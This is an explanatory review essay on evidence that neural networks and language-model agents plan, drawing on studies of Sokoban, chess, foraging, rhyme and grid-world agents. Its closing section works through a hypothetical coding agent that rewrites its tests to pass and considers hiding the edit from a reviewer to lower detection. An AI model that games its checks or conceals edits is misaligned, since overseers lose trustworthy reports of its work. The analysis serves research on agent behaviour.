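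Dreamer could instead score highly because it had learned a more general rule about reward. During training, the cheese moved around within its block, and only the square with the cheese gave a reward. A world model could learn that cheese gives a reward anywhere, or only near the top right, and either rule would predict the training rewards perfectly. An agent with the narrower rule might still walk to the corner, however well it planned.

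### Finding a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban. The network uses DRC, a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. Its memory is a set of grids with one position for each square of the board, and it updates this memory three times before every move. The network trained for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets. The investigation had five steps.

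To define what a plan would contain, the researchers gave each square two labels. One recorded the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other recorded the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. If the step or push would never happen again, its label was "never". Both labels describe the future, so the researchers could fill them in only after the network had finished the level.

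Each probe learned to predict a square's labels from only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board directly. This suggests that the network had computed where it would go, and that the probes were not solving the puzzle themselves.

The predicted pushes formed chains of arrows across the board. Several chains grew at once, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, much like a parallel two-way search. When a direct route was blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one or assigned the box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plan shown by the arrows matched the network's later moves more closely.

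The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the network's plan by changing its activity to mark the short route "never" and to point the player or box towards the long one. Edits to the last layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Edits to the first layer were less effective for boxes, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random edits. In the examples they show, the edit changed the rest of the plan as well as the next move, so it did more than trigger a turn.

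To trace the origin of planning in training, the researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies did not benefit reliably from extra thinking time until probes could read their plans well.

The probes and edits provide measured evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of plans changing.

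Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents could find these results for themselves. They gave groups of agents a trained network and asked whether it formed plans. The agents had no access to the internet or the original paper. On average, they recovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best on the findings about probes and missed the two-way search. The agents' underlying models may have seen the paper in training, but similar models in other research systems recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

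### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Much stronger evidence of the two-way search comes from the connections in another DRC network, trained on ten-by-ten boards. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They could read its plan without probes because some channels each represent pushes in one direction. High activity on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that the network plans to push a box right from there.

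The network builds a plan by combining a few simple operations:

1. It marks possible pushes next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each chain of marks by copying them to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. It puts negative marks at walls and other obstacles. These spread back along a blocked chain and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

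The copying in step 2 encodes a small piece of a world model that the network learned without being given it, namely that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the 37 other channels. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference. When they made the connections that extend chains 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, sixteen times the area of the boards it had trained on. Four other separately trained networks had the same main components.

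The network favours short routes because the chains on them meet sooner. Suppose one route from a box to its target has four squares and another has eight, and chains grow by one square from each end at every update. The chains on the short route meet after two updates and those on the long route after four, by which time the network has usually settled on the short route. Training penalised every move, but the activity in the path channels doesn't record a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

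They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger's term for a network that has learned to search. It searches for routes and judges them by a standard that differs slightly from its training reward. But its search is specific to pushing boxes and very different from a general-purpose search. Each operation alone resembles a heuristic, such as continuing in one direction unless there is a wall. This supports the idea that planning can consist of many simple learned steps, at least in a small puzzle with fixed rules.

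### Strong chess without a search program

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without this search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the transformer scored each legal move and chose the highest-scoring one.

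The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain this result. In training, the network had learned to estimate directly much of what Stockfish computes by searching.

Adding a search program still makes a large difference. The same study compared two versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. The network that proposes Leela's moves had a tournament rating of 2292 by itself, and the engine had 2858 when it ran 400 simulations per move. On the standard Elo scale, the expected score depends on the difference d between two players' ratings:

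expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a difference of 566 points, the version that searches should score about 96% against the version that does not.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that runs without a search program could still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of this in Leela's move-proposing network. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The rook's move is the third move, counting both players' moves.

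Leela's network processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a word, so the researchers could examine its activity square by square. They replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land reduced Leela's confidence in the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The same replacement on almost any other square had a much smaller effect.

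The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The component has 4,096 connections between squares, and cutting only the one from the third move's square to the first's had a larger effect than cutting all the others together. In more than a tenth of puzzles, that cut reduced the network's confidence by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random connections.

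Jenner and colleagues tested one line of play at a time, so they did not show that Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with two lines of about equal strength. Disrupting the network's activity at a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if Leela compares where the lines lead. Cruz also found information in the network about the fifth and seventh moves, though it was weak by the seventh.

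Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position, with some components used mainly when checkmate is near and others when it is not. Disrupting the network's activations on the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect in either study, which is odd for a planner because a good chess plan depends on those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Leela clearly uses information about future moves, but researchers know much less about how it produces this information than they do for the Sokoban network.

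The results of Ruoss and Jenner are compatible because Ruoss and colleagues removed the search program around a network, while Jenner and colleagues studied what happens inside one. Both networks learned from the results of searches, Ruoss's from Stockfish and Leela's from tree searches in games that Leela networks played against themselves. A network can reproduce those results partly by recognising patterns and partly by learning to look a short way ahead itself. Ruoss's network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also look ahead, but finding out would require the kind of tests that Jenner and colleagues ran on Leela.

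### When heuristics overrule look-ahead

Leela sometimes favours the right move partway through its computation and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct solution but the final output did not. In almost half of these puzzles, the correct solution ended in checkmate.

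The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. The network's preference changed, however. The correct move was usually a forcing one, such as a check or a capture, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Its later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept its own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats.

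To test whether this preference was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, with the same change, it solved 519 that it had missed before but failed 129 that it had solved.

This is good evidence that heuristics and look-ahead compete within one network. But besides restoring moves that Leela had already found, the edit let it solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making Leela more likely to sacrifice pieces would help with many of them even if look-ahead played no part.

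Training did not reward Leela for overriding its look-ahead in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training examples, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. Such positions are probably very rare in Leela's training games, where cautious play usually works. A heuristic that works in most games can therefore determine the move in an unusual position, even when the network has also computed a better one.

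### Foraging with and without a world model

In mazes, Sokoban and chess, the network can see the whole board, but a foraging animal sees only its surroundings and has to remember where it found food. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a game that poses the same problem. The agent sees a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 world. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and food runs out temporarily where it has eaten. The main agents were recurrent networks trained with a model-free method, and had no explicit world model.

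In a new world, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food by direct routes. The researchers analysed each agent's choice of food patch 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory greatly reduced performance.

The behaviour resembles planning, but an agent could produce it with memory and heuristics such as "go back to food" and "avoid places with predators". The researchers also trained decoders to predict the agent's future position from its internal activity. These predictions are weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban edits, because an agent's next position can often be guessed from its current position, direction and habits. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the agents to report their own position.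 Agents without this training did worse in large worlds, so some of the agents' skill at finding the way back may depend on help from the designers.

A later study, *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a world model improves foraging. It compared DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, with two model-free agents. An agent in a patch received a reward that started near 30 and fell by about 1% per step, and it had to decide when to leave for another patch. According to the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology, it should leave when the current reward falls to the average it can earn per step overall, including steps spent travelling.

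If the patches are 20 steps apart, the best time to leave one is after 57 steps, when the reward has fallen to about 17. If they are 40 steps apart, travel takes longer, so the agent should stay for 78 steps, until the reward is about 14. DreamerV2 learned to leave at close to the best times, and Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to its ability to anticipate.

The comparison doesn't isolate that ability. The agents differed in their networks and training settings as well as in whether they had a world model, and all of them trained for only 1.5 million steps, which favours methods that learn quickly. Each patch grew darker as its reward fell, so for any one distance between patches, an agent could leave at the right time by using the heuristic of leaving when the patch reached a certain darkness. Dreamer's imagined practice may have helped it learn such a heuristic.

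### Why planning appeared in some networks

| Network | Design | Task | Training | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze solver | Convolutional | Reach cheese in new mazes | Model-free, cheese always near one corner | Not tested; destination depends on context |
| Sokoban player | Recurrent, three updates per move | Push boxes without getting stuck | Model-free | Strong: readable plans that improve with time and change behaviour when edited |
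| Leela's network | Transformer, one pass | Chess | Imitating tree searches | Moderate: look-ahead in difficult puzzles, sometimes overruled |
| Ruoss's network | Transformer, one pass | Chess | Imitating Stockfish's estimates | Internal look-ahead not tested |
| ForageWorld agents | Recurrent | Find food with a limited view | Model-free, sometimes with position training | Weak: behaviour resembles planning |
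| DreamerV2 | World model and actor | Decide when to leave a patch | Model-based | Weak: good timing, which a heuristic could match |

The table shows no simple link between how a network was trained and whether it plans. A model-free method produced the clearest planner, while the network with an explicit world model shows little evidence of planning when it chooses actions. The Sokoban network also shows that a network can learn to plan without examples from a search program.

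A network's design probably affects how easily it learns to plan. The Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to extend a route one square at a time, and its repeated updates give it time to do so. But neither recurrence nor repeated updates seems essential. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC network without the extra updates, and in a residual network, which has no recurrent memory. This counts against Turner's suggestion that networks like the maze solver could hardly learn to search.

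The task may matter more, because in Sokoban and in difficult chess positions, a move that looks good can lose the game several steps later. New positions also vary too much for a network to memorize the right moves, so one that looks ahead will do better in training. In the foraging tasks, simple heuristics may earn almost as much reward as looking ahead. The maze solver also faced a new layout each time, but it lost only the time it took to walk back from a wrong turn.

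These comparisons can't establish the cause, because the networks differ in several ways and researchers looked for different things in each. Researchers could train the same network on ordinary Sokoban and on an easier version where the player can also pull boxes, so fewer mistakes are permanent. If it planned much less in the easier version, that would suggest irreversible mistakes encourage planning. Researchers could also train probes to predict which squares the maze solver will cross, and then edit its route. If these tests showed that it plans a route to whichever destination it is heading for, its context-dependent choice between cheese and corner would be compatible with planning.

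## Do language models and the agents built on them plan?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, and the model's earlier output becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model could plan in three ways. It can work out consequences inside a single pass, where no reader sees them. It can write them down as reasoning before it answers or acts. If it runs as an agent with tools, it can also use an outside simulator to predict what an action would do. The evidence differs for each, and a model may do well at one and badly at another.

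### Inside a single pass

Language models can answer some arithmetic problems in one pass without planning or following any overall procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models that answered problems such as 226 − 68 with no written working. They found individual neurons that each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raised the probability of answers that fitted it, and nothing like the column method that children learn. One neuron boosted results between 150 and 180. If a second boosted results ending in 8 and a third boosted results between 130 and 165, then 148 and 168 would each get a boost from two neurons, while 158, the right answer, would get one from all three.

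In Meta's Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each relevant layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers to arithmetic problems. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of these neurons as simple rules. This is an almost pure case of combining heuristics, although the heuristics support particular answers and not actions. The result also counts against the argument that training favours search because one compact procedure can replace many rules. The models learned thousands of rules even though column subtraction is a very compact procedure.

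A single pass can also chain several steps together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a representation of Texas, then used that to produce Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the output changed to Sacramento. A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

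The best-known evidence of planning in a single pass comes from rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, its internal activity already represented the words "rabbit" and "habit", so it had not left the search for a rhyme until the end of the line. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". They could also make "green" a likely ending by inserting its representation from another poem, but only at the line break.

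Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the method may have failed to detect a plan.

### How general planning in a single pass is

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looked for planning over much shorter distances. One of its test sentences begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but a model can reliably choose it only if it has already selected "accountant" as the word to follow. Among Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the representation of the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Amplifying that representation fivefold made them much better at choosing "an" in cases they had got wrong.

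The study sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one (backward planning). When Qwen-3 completed couplets, it met only the forward condition. When researchers steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it in up to about 40% of cases, compared with about 60% for rhymes they produced without steering. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. Usually the model seemed to write most of the line, detect that the end was near, and only then retrieve the sound it had to match.

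A model can even hold information about the coming rhyme without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes could predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In every other model, the swap had almost no effect. Those models took the sound from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme, and changing the activity at that word did change the rhyme. The size of the Gemma effect is uncertain because the figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates between 40% and 90%, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

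*What's the plan?* (2026) is more favorable to the idea that models plan, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The findings differ partly because the studies define planning differently. *What's the plan?* counts any representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line that influences the ending, whereas Ma and Rui asked whether the model had carried the rhyme forward to the line break. But *What's the plan?* also found that steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme in a way that helped the model reach it, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* mostly did not find in models of similar size. This disagreement about backward planning is unresolved.

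Even the clearest case, Haiku's rabbit, meets only part of the definition of planning used here. Haiku had two candidate endings and wrote towards one of them, but the experiments do not establish that it predicted how the line would turn out with each ending and chose the better result. A learned habit of activating rhyming words at a line break could supply the candidates, and Haiku could then write towards the one with the strongest association. The ability also looks tied to particular tasks. When Ma and Rui applied their probes to ordinary prose, the probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words did. However, all of these models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, and signs of planning generally increased with size, so newer models may plan considerably more.

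### Written reasoning that doesn't determine the move

A model can write out a plan but choose its action in some other way, so its written reasoning may not show how it decided. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from a model that had learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. In one, the model explained how its move would force a block and then a win, but it miscounted the pieces on the board. In the other, it wrote that only one square was empty when six were. It played the best available move both times. A plan based on the wrong board would succeed only by luck, so the moves probably came from learned responses to the board described in the prompt. Two examples can't show how often this happens.

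*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) provides more systematic evidence by turning the reasoning of models playing four-in-a-row into trees of the moves they considered. The models wrote out long sequences of moves and replies, but the formula that best predicted their choices ignored the deeper positions. When the researchers deleted selected paragraphs of the reasoning, they found that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow part of the search. Models that considered more options played better, but looking further ahead made no additional difference, unlike in human players of the same game. The models were still planning, because they compared what their moves would lead to, but they predicted much less of the game than their written reasoning suggested.

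A model can also work through steps that it never writes down. The Haiku model that Lindsey and colleagues studied used Texas as an intermediate step to get the answer "Austin", but didn't mention Texas in its output.

### A map and a plan in a grid world

Because a model's written reasoning is unreliable, researchers can instead examine the network's activity before and after the model writes it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning before each move. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids, which were 7 by 7 squares, and about 79% were optimal on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made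 no significant difference, so the model was not following a simple rule tied to a direction, such as "prefer moving right".

Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activity before it started reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids, they correctly identified about 76% of squares. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but did worse on walls. After the model had reasoned, the map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

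Another set of probes tried to predict the agent's next ten moves together. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. But it got longer sequences right less often after reasoning than before, when it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. The model's internal activity seems to contain a rough route at first and then to focus on the next step as the model reasons.

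Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes in a grid are far from random. A probe that picked up only the general direction of the goal would also beat it easily. The result is therefore better evidence that the probe found a rough direction than that it found a worked-out path.

Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's mistakes against the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This is consistent with an agent that plans sensibly with an inaccurate map. But on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some of these matches will be coincidences.

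The causal evidence that language models plan is weak. When researchers edited the plan in the Sokoban network, the player followed the new one. But when Arghal and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's activity at a single layer, in the places where their probes had read the map, its moves did not change. They could change its moves only by editing every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. Editing every layer at the grid description is close to giving the model a different map. So the model has a rough map and some information about its future moves, but nobody has shown that it uses that information to choose its moves.

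### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues then added objects to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way and a key opened it, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A random choice among the four directions brings an agent closer to a given square at most half the time, so the key seems to have attracted the agent, although walls and the position of the goal could affect this comparison. The effect was small, because about 97% of the agent's moves in these grids were optimal.

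In a third layout, the useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. If so, the agent plans but is also influenced by a learned heuristic. Suppose planning subtracts one point from a route's score for each step, and the heuristic adds half a point for the key. The agent would then choose the route with the key when two routes are equally long, but would not take a two-step detour to get it. This would explain why the agent collected the key much more often when doing so added no steps.

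A pure planner might behave the same way if it were unsure of the rules. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, so an agent might take a free key in case it needed one later. Telling the agent that the grid contains no doors and that the key does nothing would remove that reason. If the agent still went for the key, a heuristic would be the better explanation.

### Asking a simulator

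An agent with a simulator can query it and use the result instead of predicting anything itself. But when Qian and colleagues offered a simulator to nine models, five used it on fewer than 1% of the questions about images. Across the experiment, models misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

Access to the simulator sometimes made results worse. Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time, and its average success rate on the game and robotics tasks fell from 35% to 27%. The GPT-5 family was the exception, but it gained only one or two percentage points on average. GPT-5 improved more in particular games, from 77% to 89% success at crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, and from 6% to 14% at Sokoban.

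Models that called the simulator more often also succeeded less often. This could be because models call it more often when a task is difficult. But when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average success fell in all four tasks. Many agents kept revising their plans after each prediction without making progress.

The experiment shows that these models had not learned to plan with a simulator. They may still have made predictions of their own, and a model that predicts well internally would have less reason to use one. Much stronger models have appeared since, and their developers train them heavily to use tools, so the figures may be a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

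### Training agents to predict before they act

Several groups in 2026 tried to build the missing skill into the agent itself. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that teaching a model to write forecasts is not enough. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model, which answered questions by searching Wikipedia, on examples in which the agent describes what will probably happen and how likely it is to succeed. The model learned to write such forecasts, but they had little to do with what happened next, and its average score fell slightly, from 38.2% to 37.4%.

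They then changed an earlier stage of training. They took a large collection of records of agents at work and inserted, at various points, summaries of what came next. After practising on these, the model benefited from writing forecasts, and its score rose from 39.9% to 41.8%. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded forecasts that came true, as well as accurate estimates of success:

reward for an estimate = outcome − (estimate − outcome)²

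The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance of success earns 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. At 20%, it would earn 0.36 or −0.04, so overconfidence increases the penalty for failure. The finished model scored 50.6%, compared with 46.1% for a model given ordinary training and reinforcement learning without forecasts. On competition mathematics the gain was smaller, from 28.0% to 29.5%.

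Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. The models had to make a target item by combining ingredients, using recipes learned in training. One version named its next action directly, while the other first wrote out which items it would need and what each combination would produce. On tasks of one to five steps, the version that wrote predictions succeeded 98.9% of the time and the direct version 89.5%. On the longest tasks, the gap grew to about 46 percentage points. The direct version used less text and learned faster. This is the trade-off one would expect between planning and heuristics, though some of the predicting version's advantage may come simply from having more text in which to compute.

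Men and colleagues also tested whether a model that has learned short plans can combine them into long ones. After training only on short tasks, models solved 93% of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but none of the long ones. Adding medium-length tasks and a twentieth of the available long examples raised the figure for long tasks to 11%, and using half of the long examples raised it to 79%. A general-purpose search should combine familiar short plans into plans of any length. These models needed training on long tasks, which fits the view that deliberation is itself a series of learned steps. They were small and trained on artificial data, so a model trained on a large share of human writing might generalise better.

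In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how computer systems respond to commands. In one example, it had to fix an email server's settings. The trained model predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before consulting its routing rules, so changing the routing alone would not work. It changed the list of recipients instead. Before this training, the model had predicted the opposite order and ran out of time trying fixes that could not succeed. This is a good illustration of written planning, because the new prediction led the model to choose a different fix. On a set of command-line tasks, the share of correct predictions in the model's reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training.

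In *WMLLM* (2026), the agent must predict the consequences of a proposed solution before it acts, and its prediction error affects its reward. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned to predict the meaning of a future situation rather than its exact wording, and to consider several possible customer replies. The agent in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) comes closest to the planner in the two corridors. It generates four candidate actions, a world model predicts the situation after each, and a critic estimates the chance of success from there. The researchers also used these comparisons to train a policy that acts without making them, which is amortisation.

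These projects show that language models can learn to choose by predicting consequences. They are weaker evidence about models without such training, and the agent in *Internalizing the Future* shows that text may look like foresight without containing any.

### Losing track of the world

A planner also needs to know the current state of the world, which is harder when there is more to remember. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave agents tasks such as moving objects between rooms and containers in the right order. After every action, the agent updated a written description of its surroundings, and the researchers compared this description with the actual surroundings.

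Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, always succeeded when it had to track five rooms, containers and objects in total, and always failed with twenty or more. In a finer-grained test, its success rate fell sharply at about 14. The threshold was about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B, so larger models did not always do better. Song and Cai chose this puzzle partly because success dropped sharply in a pilot test, so the decline may be more gradual in other tasks.

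The order of the errors is more informative. In 71% to 78% of the failures near the threshold where the researchers could time both events, the agent's description became badly inaccurate before the agent tried anything impossible, typically two steps before. An impossible action came first in at most 3%. In one group of runs with Haiku, the description's accuracy fell from 84% three steps before the first impossible action to 39% when it happened.

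These agents were therefore often choosing actions for a situation that no longer existed. A planner and a set of heuristics would both choose badly if given the same wrong description, so these failures don't show how the agents chose. A failure on a long task is also poor evidence that an agent can't plan, because the agent may plan well but have lost track of the current situation.

### What success on day-long tasks shows

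By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This requires an agent to put many steps in a workable order, keep track of a program as it changes, and recover when something breaks. Fixed responses to whatever is on the screen would not be enough. An agent that can do this for a wide range of goals must also contain a good deal of information about the effects of its actions, for the reasons Richens and colleagues give.

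But the length of a task measures how long a person would need, and an agent may complete it without ever predicting more than a step or two ahead. Suppose a task takes 500 actions, and each has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that causes failure unless fixed. An agent that never notices its mistakes will succeed less than 1% of the time. If it runs the program after each change and catches and fixes 95% of its mistakes, it will succeed about 78% of the time, with no more foresight than before. Software suits this approach unusually well because an agent can run a test in seconds and undo a change that fails.

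A model could also rely on what it learned in training instead of predicting consequences. Developers train models on enormous numbers of programming problems, so a model may have learned which step usually comes next in a given kind of project. A to-do list written at the start of a task might come from comparing several approaches or from following a template that has worked before.

Actions that an agent can't test or undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of a database or emailing its customers, are more revealing because the agent has to get the decision right without seeing the result first. Even so, an agent that makes a backup before deleting anything may have predicted the loss of the data, or it may have learned that programmers make backups.

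## What does each account predict an agent will do in new situations?

A forecast about an agent in a new situation depends on whether it is a one-goal planner, which judges all its predicted outcomes by the same standard, a contextual planner, which judges them by influences such as shards that are active only in some contexts, or a voting agent, which acts on heuristic votes. These agents should respond differently to four kinds of change:

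| Change | One-goal planner | Contextual planner | Voting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means that training never rewarded becomes available | Uses it if it serves the goal | Uses it if active influences favour it overall | Uses it only if it resembles actions that earned reward |
| The agent learns of a new consequence | Changes course if the consequence affects the goal | Changes course if the consequence matters to an active influence | Carries on, unless the news is itself a learned cue |
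| The context changes but the consequences don't | Ranks outcomes as before | May rank outcomes differently | May act differently if familiar cues have changed |
| The agent has more time to think | Finds better ways to reach the goal | Finds better plans, and may activate other influences | Changes little |

The test with a new consequence is harder to interpret for language models. They have read many warnings, so a model may have learned to avoid whatever a warning mentions without working out what would happen. An experimenter can rule this out by giving the agent information whose importance becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning. Suppose an agent is about to edit file A and learns that a nightly job copies file B over file A. A planner can work out that its edit will be gone by morning, but a learned rule about warnings wouldn't apply, because the information isn't phrased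 as a warning.

Consistency is also easy to misjudge. A planner with a single goal may usually drive to work but take the train when the roads are icy, even though its ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

### A coding agent that can alter its grader

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it when its programs pass tests. During training, the agent can read the tests but not change them. In its new job, a permissions mistake lets it edit the test file. The tests have a 60% chance of passing if it tries to fix the program and a 99% chance if it rewrites the tests.

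A one-goal planner's behavior depends on its goal. If the goal is to make the tests pass, the planner rewrites the tests, although training never rewarded this. If the goal is working software, it fixes the program, because rewriting the tests doesn't help. Both goals would have earned the same reward in training, so we can't tell whether an agent will cheat just from knowing that it plans.

Suppose the planner wants the tests to pass and learns that a reviewer catches half of all edits to the test file and rejects the work in those cases. Rewriting the tests now has about a 50% chance of success, so the planner fixes the program. With more time to think, it might find a way to hide its edit. If that cuts the reviewer's chance of catching the edit to 10%, rewriting the tests has an 89% chance of success, so the planner does that instead.

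Suppose a contextual planner adds together a pull of strength 5 towards passing tests, multiplied by the chance of passing, and an aversion of strength 4 to misleading people, which is active only when someone is taking part in the conversation. In an automated overnight job, rewriting the tests scores 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 and fixing the program scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the agent rewrites the tests. With an engineer in the conversation, rewriting the tests scores only 4.95 − 4 = 0.95, so the agent fixes the program. Telling the agent that a hospital will run the code might activate a concern for patients, even overnight. With more thinking, the agent might find a better way to cheat, or it might think of the engineer who will read the results in the morning, which could activate the aversion.

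The voting agent might have earned reward in training by editing whichever file the error message named. If this left it with a vote of strength 3 for editing the named file and one of strength 2 for editing the main program, it edits the test file when the error message names that file, without predicting that the tests will then pass. News about the reviewer doesn't change the votes, and the agent won't hide its edit unless hiding things has earned reward before.

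All three agents can rewrite the tests, so this behavior alone doesn't show how an agent decided. Changing how often the reviewer catches edits should affect only the two planners, while changing which file appears in the error message should affect only the voting agent. Adding an engineer to the conversation should affect the contextual planner. It could also affect a one-goal planner that expects the engineer to notice the edits, so the experimenter has to keep the chance of detection the same.

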